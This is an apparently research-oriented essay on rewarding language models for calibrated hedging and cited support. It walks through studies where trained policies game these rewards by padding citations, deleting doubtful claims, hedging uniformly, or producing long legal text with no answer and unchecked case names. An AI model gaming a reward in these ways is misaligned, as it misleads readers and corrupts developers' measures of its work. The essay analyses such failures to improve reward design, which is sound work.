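# Training assistants on hedge and support detectors: calibration or its appearance

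## How certainty and evidence are scored, and how the score becomes a reward

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "probably" or "may", that lowers the certainty of a claim. Language models hedge, but their hedges carry little information about which answers are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The AUROC, which measures how well tone alone separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

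Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Developers could try to improve it by measuring the mismatch automatically and training the model to reduce it. This requires a hedge detector, which scores how certain a text sounds, and a support detector, which scores whether evidence or a cited source backs the text's claims. Comparing the two results gives a certainty-versus-evidence score, which developers can train the model to improve. However, the model might raise this score in ways that don't leave the reader better informed.

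### Detecting hedges

The simplest hedge detector is a word list. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, uses a list of 57 words, from "apparently" to "usually". Any word on the list counts as a hedge whatever its context, so a "may" inside a quotation counts the same as one in the writers' own voice. The list also includes "around", so "the participants sat around a table" would count as a hedged sentence.

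Regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings of text, fix some of this. The patterns in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) skip a hedge when "not", "never" or another negation is among the three words before it. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) looks for admissions of ignorance such as "not well versed", and one of its patterns allows at most 25 characters, and no full stop, between the hedge and the thing hedged. Both methods reduce false matches, but the program still has no access to meaning, and its results still depend on who compiled the list. Three reviewers went through the 536 hedging terms in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) and judged that 104 had no effect on certainty and that 46 raised it, including "definitely" and "always", which a raw count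 over that lexicon would score as hedges.

A trained mapper reads the whole sentence and returns a number. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four language models write answers at five levels of confidence, then paid annotators to rate 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100. A small network trained on human ratings had a mean squared error of 50.68 on the test sentences, or a typical error of about 7 points. GPT-5, when asked directly for a rating, had a mean squared error of 183.23, or about 13.5 points. The small network also took 1.32 seconds to do a job that took the large models nine minutes or more, so Tao and colleagues recommend it for online training.

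The 7-point error is probably an underestimate. The researchers threw out ratings more than one standard deviation from the average and tested only on sentences with at least three remaining ratings. That left 1,622 sentences, of which just 64 expressed high confidence. The error was therefore measured on sentences where readers mostly agree, although readers often disagree. For this reason, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents a hedged sentence as a distribution of perceived probabilities. The mean gives the typical reading, and the concentration shows how far readers agree. A reward based on a single number discards the information about agreement.

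The third kind of detector is a judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) use a judge to rate decisiveness, the probability a reader would give a claim from its wording alone. They then compare that rating with the answering model's internal confidence. On short texts, their judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.884. A judge can also follow instructions that can't be written as a word list. For example, the rubric in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), which awards 0 to 4 points for hedging, tells the judge to score toward zero when a text has only empty filler and no real limit on its certainty. The rubric doesn't guarantee that a judge will follow that instruction when the model in training is rewarded for producing convincing filler.

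The unit of scoring matters as much as the type of detector. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) uses a trained estimator to score each sentence's certainty from 1 to 6, then averages the scores over the response. A response with four sentences at 6 and a closing caveat at 1 averages 5, the same as a response with five sentences at 5. Adding a stock disclaimer at the end can therefore lower the average without changing how the doubtful sentence is worded.

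All these detectors assess only wording, so each should give the same score to "The capital of Australia is probably Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is probably Sydney."

### Detecting support

An entailment classifier can score the evidence side of the comparison with little compute. It takes a passage and a claim, and outputs the probabilities that the claim follows from the passage, contradicts it, or does neither. The first probability can serve as the support score.

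Model judges can give finer verdicts. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests medical answers, the judge receives a question, one sentence from an answer, and the verbatim quotation that the sentence cites from a clinical guideline. It must decide from the quotation alone, and when two verdicts seem equally apt, it must pick the one that gives the claim less credit. If the claim isn't fully supported, the judge must also decide whether it overstates a point in the quotation or adds one that isn't there. This distinction matters for hedging because softer wording can fix an overstatement, but an added point has to be sourced or removed.

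A support judge compares a claim with a text but does not check whether the text is true. *The Facade of Truth* (2026), a study of fabricated evidence, grades support from 1 to 5, and a forged document that states the claim outright would meet its description of a 5. Judges can also score too generously. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) documents language models rating search results as more relevant than human assessors do. If they are similarly lenient with citations, they will accept a source on roughly the right topic as support.

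A subtler problem is that hedges affect the support score. The rubric in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) treats a claim's hedges as part of its wording, so "likely" or "often" changes what the evidence has to show. This is sensible for an audit, because evidence of exceptions doesn't contradict a claim that allowed for them. In a score that compares certainty with evidence, however, the same hedge would count twice. Suppose a claim has support 0.4 when stated without hedges. The model correctly hedges it down to certainty 0.4, but the judge's support score rises to 0.9 because the weaker wording is easier to support. The score then shows a gap of 0.5 even though the claim is correctly hedged. To avoid this, the support detector has to score the claim without its hedges.

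A combined score already exists for scientific papers. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. They had eight language models gather the evidence for each claim from the body of the paper and rate how far the wording exceeded it. Two human evaluators rated 30 of these cases, and the agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect), which is decent, though the sample is small. The overstatement score runs from 0 for a well-stated claim to 1 for a clearly overstated one, so it doesn't measure understatement. That is harmless in a tool for catching exaggeration but would be a serious defect in a reward, as a small example below shows.

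### From score to reward

Reinforcement learning turns any such score into a training signal. The language model in training goes by the name of policy. The method that recurs in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt. The detector scores each answer. A program then works out how far each score lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

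$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. Training adjusts the policy to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The cycle then repeats with new answers. A penalty usually keeps the policy near its starting point, with the distance measured as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

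Only comparisons within the group matter, so if every answer gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out. Dividing by the standard deviation also means that a trivial difference in scores can produce the same advantage as a large one. Suppose three answers score 0.70 and a fourth scores 0.71 because it happens to contain an extra "perhaps". The fourth answer's advantage is about 1.7, the same as if the other three had scored 0.10 and the fourth 0.90.

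The score can be very crude, such as a count of hedges that a fixed rule computes from the text. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) used GRPO to train 20 separate policies on rewards of this kind, such as vocabulary diversity, formality and readability.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, the measure is the proxy reward, the score used in training. The true reward is what that score was meant to measure, which here is whether readers come away with the right degree of belief in each claim. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the true reward stays flat or falls.

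Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. Smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to imitate its preferences and served as the proxy. The researchers then optimised policies against the proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

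$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger proxy models and more preference data gave better gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence did not improve the trade-off and worked much like stopping early.

They argue that if a proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimising the proxy still raises the true reward, though by less than the proxy indicates. Since the true reward did fall, either the noise took another form or the policy had moved to answers where the proxy and the true reward diverge. A hedge detector that makes scattered mistakes is therefore less worrying than one that consistently misjudges a particular feature, such as the closing disclaimer above.

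*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the range where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. It notes that the same rise and fall has since been found in methods that use no separate reward model, and that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the amount of preference data. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a version for checklists, in which models pad their answers to meet completeness criteria.

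In the experiment closest to the present subject, *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately put hedging into the reward. The reward model was trained on pairs of answers. In 80% of the pairs, the preferred answer was the one that followed the instructions correctly. In the other 20%, both answers were equally correct or equally wrong, and the preferred one hedged. A policy trained against this reward model with GRPO first got better at following instructions, then used more and more hedging words as its correctness declined. By step 112, it was attaching "possibly" to one clause after another in its answer to a riddle. When hedging pairs made up only 10% of the data, the same problems appeared in milder form.

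To fix this, the study grouped scores that were too close together for the reward model to separate reliably and treated each group as a tie. This removed the tiny differences that GRPO would otherwise magnify, and in the study's runs it reduced hedging while preserving correctness. The study used a single base model and rewarded hedges regardless of the evidence. It therefore shows how readily a policy learns to hedge when hedging is rewarded, but not what happens when the reward depends on whether the hedging matches the evidence.

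### Four claims, several ways to a perfect score

The average gap between certainty and support can hide large gaps on individual claims. In an invented example, a model's answer contains four claims, each stated with certainty 0.9. The support detector returns 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. The gaps are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.30.

The model can reduce that figure to zero as the designers intended, by hedging the two weak claims until their certainty scores match their support scores of 0.4 and 0.2. It can also delete the two weak claims, since the other two have no gap between certainty and support. Or it can leave the wording alone and pad the weak claims with citations until their detected support reaches 0.9.

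These answers differ greatly in true reward. A reader of the hedged answer gets four claims and learns which two are shaky. Deletion is harder to judge. A good editor might well cut the claim with support 0.2, but a model that cuts everything uncertain is of little use on hard questions. Padding leaves the reader worse off than the original answer did, because the two weak claims now look well sourced. GRPO's advantages don't reflect these differences. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the mean gap, and a group contains the original answer and one answer of each other kind. The original scores 0.70 and gets an advantage of about −1.7. The other three score 1.00 and get about +0.6 each, so training pushes toward all of them equally.

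Whether blanket hedging is penalized depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose the model states all four claims at a certainty of 0.2. A penalty that counts only overclaiming, like the overstatement scale in *RIGOURATE*, is zero, because no claim is more certain than its evidence supports. A symmetric penalty also counts underclaiming, so the gaps are 0.7, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, and their mean is 0.40, which is worse than the original answer's.

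| Answer | Mean absolute gap | Overclaiming only | Mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four claims at 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.185 |
| Weak claims hedged to 0.4 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak claims deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detected support padded to 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four claims at 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.095 |
| All four claims at 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.255 |

A symmetric penalty protects less against uniform hedging than it appears to. Adding "probably" to every claim, which sets them all at 0.6, gives a penalty of 0.30, the same as the original overconfidence. Any other uniform level between 0.4 and 0.9 gives the same result. With squared gaps, the uniform 0.6 roughly halves the penalty, from 0.185 to 0.095, so a policy that has not yet learned to tell its strong claims from its weak ones would be rewarded for hedging all of them a little.

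The absolute gap can also reward exaggerated confidence when the target is a plain right or wrong instead of a graded level of support. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a penalty equal to the distance between the model's confidence and 1 if the answer is correct, or 0 if it is not. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.42 when it honestly reports 0.7 confidence, but only 0.30 when it reports full confidence. A term in *SEVA* (2026), a system that trains a fact-checking model, has the same flaw. It adds 0.15 times the stated confidence when the verdict is right and subtracts 0.10 times the confidence when it is wrong, so full confidence earns the most reward on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds 40%. The paper justifies the asymmetry by the serious harm of confident errors, though that reason would call for a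 larger penalty than bonus. Proper scoring rules, under which honest confidence scores best on average, remove the incentive to exaggerate, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) orders a range of reward schemes by whether they punish overconfidence or underconfidence more. A certainty-versus-evidence score would bring this incentive back if its support detector gave only yes-or-no verdicts.

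None of these penalties separates matched hedging from deletion or padding, since all three behaviors score zero in every column. Theory partly predicts which of the three a trained model will favor. For a reward $r$ and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, Hamidieh and colleagues use the standard result that the ideal trained policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. When two answers earn the same reward, that factor cancels and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If the starting model deletes a doubtful claim four times as often as it hedges it correctly, the ideal trained model does too.

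Real training may favour already common behaviour even more, because a policy learns only from the answers it samples. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models had to choose between a key and a hammer after the key had failed. Where the starting model seldom tried the hammer, reinforcement learning reduced the probability of trying it by between a quarter and a half. Hedging weak claims but not strong ones may be similarly rare, because ordinary models' hedges are poor at separating wrong answers from right ones. A policy seems more likely to sample answers that delete a sentence or add a citation.

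## A legal model rewarded for citations, legal terms and length

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal terms and length. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was right. The trained model wrote longer responses with more citations, but almost nine in ten responses contained no usable answer.

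### The reward and the result

The policy was Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters. The questions came from 16 tasks in the legal reasoning benchmark LegalBench, covering subjects such as hearsay, jurisdiction and consumer contracts. The prompt told the model to end with either "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". A program looked for that line, and a response without it couldn't count as correct.

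The reward for a response $y$ was

$$r(y) = 1.0\,\tilde{c}(y) + 0.7\,\tilde{l}(y) + 0.3\,\tilde{w}(y)$$

where $\tilde{c}$, $\tilde{l}$ and $\tilde{w}$ stand for the numbers of citations, legal terms and words. The tilde means that each count is relative to the untrained model. The program subtracted the average over 24 of that model's responses, divided by the standard deviation, and capped the result at 3 in either direction. Those responses averaged 108 words, and the cap on length came at about 308 words, so the standard deviation must have been about 67 words. Every extra 67 words therefore earned 0.3.

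Sahoo and Shenk trained the model with GRPO for 476 steps, using eight responses to each prompt. They limited each response to 256 tokens, then tested the model under the same limit on 320 questions it hadn't seen.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Responses with a proper answer line | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy where there was an answer line | 0.556 | 0.657 |
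| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per response | 107.1 | 193.4 |

Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks and reached zero on nine. The missing answer lines account for the whole drop. Only about 35 of the 320 responses had an answer line after training, and about 23 of those were right.

There is no good evidence that the model chose which questions to leave unanswered based on whether it knew the law. If it had learned to answer only when it knew the law, it would have been right much more often when it did answer. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but with only 35 answers the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 79%, which includes the earlier figure. In a smaller test on 84 questions, accuracy fell from 54.2% to 20%, which was one right answer out of five.

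How bad the collapse looks also depends on how unanswered questions are scored. Sahoo and Shenk tracked a "true reward" alongside the one used in training, with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Calculated from the table's figures, the average over the 320 questions fell from 0.10 before training to about 0.03 after. The fall is small because the untrained model was barely better than chance, so its wrong answers cancelled most of its right ones. The loss of answers would matter more to a lawyer who needed one, though relying on the untrained model would also have been unwise.

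Although length had the smallest weight in the reward, it changed the most, by 1.84 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for citations and 0.73 for legal terms. This is probably because length varies in nearly every group of eight responses, which gives GRPO differences to reinforce, while the untrained model produced only about one citation in every 18 responses on the test questions.

### Was silence the best policy?

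Sahoo and Shenk argue that refusing to commit was the optimal response to their reward. Their proposition assumes that the numbers of citations, legal terms and words don't depend on whether a response gives an answer. If so, removing the answer line leaves the reward unchanged, and a policy that never answers earns at least as much as any policy with the same surface features. It earns strictly more than a policy that sometimes replies with only "Answer: Yes", because two words score badly on all three counts.

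This proves less than it seems to, because it is brevity that lowers the reward in the last step. A policy that writes the same long essay and then answers correctly earns as much reward as one that stops after the essay, so both are optimal.

Under the standard result for KL-penalized training, the ideal trained policy keeps equally rewarded answers in their starting proportions. The untrained model gave a proper answer line 90% of the time, so the ideal policy would do the same if the independence assumption held for the untrained model's responses. The trained model's observed rate was 10.9%, which suggests that the assumption failed.

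The 256-token limit is the obvious explanation. After training, 193 words took up nearly all of it, so the 308 words at which the length reward stopped growing would need about 400 tokens. The policy could therefore keep earning reward for length right up to the limit, and its instructions were to put the answer last. Responses averaged 136 tokens at step 5, 250 over the second half of training, and exactly 256 by the end, when the limit was presumably cutting most of them off before they reached an answer.

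Sahoo and Shenk say that the limit strengthens their proposition, since an answer line takes up space that could earn other reward. The limit does make missing answers more likely, but it could also explain them without the "strategic abstention" of the paper's subtitle, because a model can run out of space without having learned any reluctance to commit. They acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations and suggest testing the trained model again with a higher limit. If the answers came back, truncation would be the cause. If the model finished its essays and still gave no answer, that would be evidence of learned reluctance. They left this test to future work, so the experiment shows that the policy produced longer text at the expense of answers, but not that it learned to avoid answering.

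The reward is also a limiting case because it had no correctness term, hedge detector or support detector. The content of a response affected it only through word counts, whereas a certainty-versus-evidence score would at least depend on the sources' contents. The result shows what can happen when evidence has no influence on the reward, and a weak support detector would move training partway toward that case.

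The study proposes several repairs but tests none. One is to add a correctness term to the reward. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 under the original reward, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0, so Sahoo and Shenk calculate that the term would need a weight above roughly 2 for a terse correct answer to compete. But only 55.6% of the answers the untrained model gave were right, so answering would earn it an average true reward of about 0.11, and the weight would have to be near 19 for terse answers to compete on average.

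Getting a long response to include an answer would take a far smaller change in reward. Two words of length are worth less than 0.01 in reward, so even a small penalty for a missing answer line should be enough, provided the line fits within the limit. Sahoo and Shenk suggest a penalty of at least 0.5, and recommend putting the answer first and capping the length reward below the token limit.

### The diagnostics and the citation audit

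Sahoo and Shenk also tried four ways of detecting the problem during or after training.

The Goodhart Divergence Metric is the correlation between the training reward and the true reward over a moving window. It stayed near zero throughout and ended at −0.020. The two rewards were hardly correlated to begin with, so this case differs from the experiments of Gao and colleagues, where the gold score rose before it fell. A near-zero reading is still useful because it shows that the training reward was a poor measure of the true reward from the start.

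The Regret Gap, which is the rise in the training reward minus a scaled version of the rise in the true reward, ended at 1.097. The scale comes from the first tenth of training, when the two rewards are supposed to move together, but in this run they didn't. The first tenth ended at about step 48, and accuracy on the 84 held-out questions had already dropped from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.333 at step 45. The calibration period therefore included part of the failure the metric was supposed to detect.

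The Confidence Theater Score rates how lawyerly a response looks on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose from 0.836 to 0.982, but the way it scales its inputs means it measures little except length. One response from the trained model restated a severability clause for 203 words, with no citations, no legal terms and no answer, and scored 0.988. Before training, the model had answered the same question correctly in two words and scored 0.445. Long responses score high whether or not they answer the question, and the score stopped varying once nearly every response reached the token limit.

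The Citation Plausibility Rate checks whether citations have the right form. For a citation to a law report, it checks the volume, page and year. For a bare case name, it only requires each party's name to have at least three characters. In the 84 trained responses, the program found 12 case names, eight of them distinct, and all 12 passed. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times. "Bowers v. Hardy" looks like a garbled *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a real Supreme Court case.

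The audit doesn't establish how many of the cases were invented, because Sahoo and Shenk didn't check the names against a case database. The program also kept only one word of each party's name, so "States v. Scott" was probably *United States v. Scott*. The audit does show that the format check is useless as a filter here, since almost any pair of surnames would pass. Sahoo and Shenk recommend rewarding only citations that match a database entry. That would stop a policy from earning reward for invented cases, but real cases that are irrelevant would still count. This kind of padding is easier to measure in tasks with an exact checker.

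### How judges and reward models respond to hedges

Few developers would choose a reward this crude. They are more likely to use a model judge or a reward model trained on people's preferences, but these may also respond to surface features, even if nobody intended it.

Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* that model judges mostly marked hedged answers down. For their test, EMBER, they took answers that people had already marked as right or wrong and had GPT-4o insert common hedges, such as "I'm not sure", without changing the content. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to be marked. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form but 47.8% of the hedged versions. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 92.7% to 73.7%.

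Llama-3-8B also rejected more wrong answers when they contained hedges, 87.2% compared with 46.8%, so it seems to have treated the hedge itself as a sign of error. By contrast, Llama-3-70B lost only three points on correct answers, and GPT-4-turbo gained two. Human annotators were almost unaffected, with 87.3% accuracy on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

Newer models have replaced these judges, but a similar bias persists in recent reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the leader on a standard benchmark. It started from a sensible ranking that puts a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was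 the hedged one. Training a policy against such a model would reward it for dropping hedges from wrong answers, where readers need them.

Fein and colleagues also found a fairly simple correction. They measured the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, then removed that component before the model computed its score. With the correction, each reward model scored direct wording higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where it had ranked them wrongly. That is close to what a reward for calibration should do. However, the hedge in their main test was an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", so the result provides little evidence about hedges on individual claims in a long answer.

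A reward model can also learn to favor hedges by accident. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) studies how training on harmful advice affects reward models. As a harmless control, Puri and Prakash trained one on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, labeling the politer answer in each pair as preferred. The politer answers happened to contain 37% more hedges. The correlation between the model's preference for one answer over another and the difference in their hedge counts rose from 0.07 before this training to 0.26 afterwards.

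A correlation of 0.26 is modest, and hedges may not fully explain it, because the preferred answers were also 29% longer. Puri and Prakash also didn't train a policy against the altered model. But nobody had asked for hedging in their study, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately built it into their reward model. A developer who collects preferences for politeness could end up with a weaker version of the same incentive.

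Hedging can also help a policy avoid penalties from a judge that looks for false claims. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training image-captioning models, guards against this by allowing each caption a number of uncertain phrases based on its length. It multiplies the reward by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905, for each phrase above the allowance, so five extra hedges reduce the reward to about 61%. This discourages excess hedging but does not check whether the hedges fall on doubtful details, so a policy could put its allowed hedges on the safest claims. The multiplier also penalizes hedging only when the reward is positive, because moving a negative reward closer to zero raises it.

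### How readers and judges respond to citations

Users of AI search tools seem to like citations even when they don't support anything. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared two anonymous answers to their own questions. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how much each feature of an answer raises its odds of winning. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so a one-unit advantage on the study's normalized scale would turn an even contest into roughly 55 to 45. The coefficient for length was larger, at 0.334.

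For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, practically no difference. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in ways that the statistical model didn't include. If the pattern is causal, though, a reward model trained on such votes would reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

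Other studies differ on how general the effect is. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) also found that answers with more citations got more votes, but the effect was no longer significant in conversations where both answers cited news sources. *OmniScientist* (2025), which describes a research platform for human and AI scientists, reports that answers with more citations consistently won more votes, even when the answers barely discussed the references. On *SciArena* (2025), where researchers compare answers to scientific questions, citation count had a weaker effect than in Search Arena, and voters preferred citations that supported the claims.

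In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, separating the number of citations from their diversity, or how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources. They also controlled for length and for how much of the content was unique to each answer. An increase of one standard deviation in citation count lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in diversity raised it by 1.8. With diversity held constant, extra citations are largely repeats of the same sources, so the researchers judging the answers may have been penalizing the most obvious kind of padding. A policy that padded with a different irrelevant source each time would raise both measures.

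The model judges in the same study varied much more than the researchers did. All four favored diverse citations, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. A higher citation count had no significant effect with two of the judges, but it lowered an answer's chances by 2.1 points with Llama and by 12.8 points with Skywork, the only one trained specifically as a reward model. None of the four could open the sources. A policy trained against Skywork might therefore learn to cite less, even when the omitted citations were good.

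## Citation padding where the true reward can be computed

In the votes on search tools and scientific answers, a person or a language model had to decide whether a citation was relevant, so the measure of padding was open to dispute. Training logs can't show whether such judgments were right. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a checker that accepts every right answer along with some wrong ones. Its scores don't depend on which accepted answers are wrong, so the full record of prompts, answers, scores and gradients would look the same if every accepted answer were right. Finding the errors requires outside information, such as an audit of individual answers.

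In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. For every answer, a program could compute which of the cited reasons mattered, which gave an exact score. They trained some models on this score and others on flawed checkers, and tracked the exact score for all of them.

### An exact score for cited reasons

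The requests come from AI agents asking to use a tool, for instance to send an email. Ten facts describe each request, including the tool, the user's role, the destination, whether the message contains credentials, and the number of earlier violations. Each fact has a few possible values, which makes 124,416 possible contexts. The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that matches determines the decision.

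A program can work out every decision in advance if the number of contexts is finite. To test whether a set of facts suffices for a decision, it holds those facts fixed and varies all the others. If the decision never changes, the set is sufficient. If no smaller part of the set is sufficient, the set is a minimal sufficient reason. Ten facts have only 1,024 subsets, so the program can list every minimal reason for every decision.

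A decision can have more than one minimal reason. Suppose one rule blocks interns who send credentials to a public website, and another blocks unauthenticated users with two earlier violations. A request that breaks both rules has two minimal reasons, one made of three facts and one made of two.

Let $E$ be the facts that an explanation cites, $M$ the collection of minimal reasons, and $U$ all the facts that appear in at least one of them. Causal precision is the share of cited facts that matter, and causal recall is how much of the best-covered minimal reason the explanation includes:

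$$P = \frac{|E \cap U|}{|E|} \qquad C = \max_{m \in M} \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}$$

The exact reward is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $C$, $2PC/(P+C)$, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. In the example, citing the three facts of the first reason gives precision 1, recall 1 and reward 1. Citing all ten facts gives precision 0.5, recall 1 and reward 0.67.

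Finding the cited facts is an inexact step. A program does it by matching phrases in the explanation, and Arunkumar and colleagues checked its results against a language model's readings, not people's.

### Padding under a sufficiency check

The sufficiency checker scores whether the cited facts, taken together, are enough to determine the decision, and gives partial credit to sets that fall short. Adding facts to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, and citing all ten always suffices. A support detector that considers all of an answer's sources together would have the same weakness, since an irrelevant source does not reduce the support from a relevant one.

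Besides leaving padding unpunished, the sufficiency checker encourages it. Suppose three facts decide a case. An explanation that cites only two of them has precision 1, recall 0.67 and an exact reward of 0.80. One that cites all three plus five irrelevant facts has precision 0.375, recall 1 and an exact reward of 0.55. The sufficiency checker gives full marks to the second and less to the first, so a policy that can't reliably identify the deciding facts scores better by citing more facts.

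The policy in the main experiment was Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. After supervised training on a teacher model's explanations, it went through 150 steps of reinforcement learning with groups of eight answers and GRPO-style advantages. It trained on 12 sets of rules, and the test consisted of 96 requests under four other sets. Its true reward on the test was 0.731 at the start.

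Two runs with the exact reward ended at 0.838 and 0.905, a mean of 0.871. In one run with the sufficiency checker, the proxy reward finished at 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667, and a second run ended at 0.639. The number of facts cited per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, but dropped to just under four in the exact-reward runs. One late explanation from a sufficiency run cited the user's role, missing authentication, type of access, earlier violations, the tool, the destination, some personal data and some credentials, though only three of these eight facts mattered.

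The first run's fall of 0.064 is about 2.4 standard errors, so the padding probably made the explanations worse. Most of the loss, though, is the improvement that the exact reward would have brought. The explanations also got shorter, from 65 to 57 words in the first run and from 68 to 58 in the second. Monitoring only length would have missed the padding here, although length changed most in Sahoo and Shenk's legal model.

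Arunkumar and colleagues then rewarded causal recall alone. The proxy reward reached 0.974, the true reward ended at 0.692, and the number of cited facts rose from 6.1 to 7.4. They chose this checker to test whether the padding depended on the sufficiency formula, and found that it doesn't. But both formulas have the same flaw, because neither penalizes extra facts. Comparing recall alone with the exact reward is more useful, because they differ only in the precision term. With that term, citations fell and the true reward rose.

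### Saturation, dilution and no harm

Padding was one of four outcomes. The second, saturation, came from a checker that rewarded only the right decision word. The prompt already gave the model the decision, so nearly every explanation got full marks. When all the scores in a group are equal, the advantages are zero, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The true reward ended at 0.714, about where it began. The sufficiency and recall-only runs also had between 51 and 75 steps with no update, presumably because all eight explanations in a group had cited enough to earn the maximum.

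Random errors produced the third outcome, dilution. The checker flipped each fact's status between cited and not cited with a fixed probability. At 5%, the true reward still reached 0.821. At 15%, it ended at 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs, and at 30%, at 0.641.

These losses look large beside the ones *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports for code training. At the error rates tested, up to 20%, average performance stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free result, though at 20% the confidence interval allowed a loss of 2.9 points. The kind of noise probably explains much of the difference. In the paper's main experiment, an error flipped the test results for a whole group of answers, which reverses every advantage in the group. At a 20% error rate, the average push is therefore 0.8 minus 0.2, or 60% of its normal strength, and still in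 the right direction. When the checker misjudges each of ten facts separately 15% of the time, about 80% of explanations have at least one fact misjudged, and these errors change which explanation in a group scores highest.

The training recipe matters too. An earlier recipe had a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no cap on update size. With it, the 15% run collapsed to 0.083, but one exact-reward run also fell to 0.401, so the noise wasn't the only cause.

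Three other checkers did little or no harm. One used an outdated set of rules that lacked one rule, and its runs ended at 0.875 and 0.840. It scored explanations far too low but ranked them mostly correctly, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on the ranking. Another couldn't distinguish related facts, such as the different kinds of sensitive data in a message, and its runs ended at 0.844 and 0.806.

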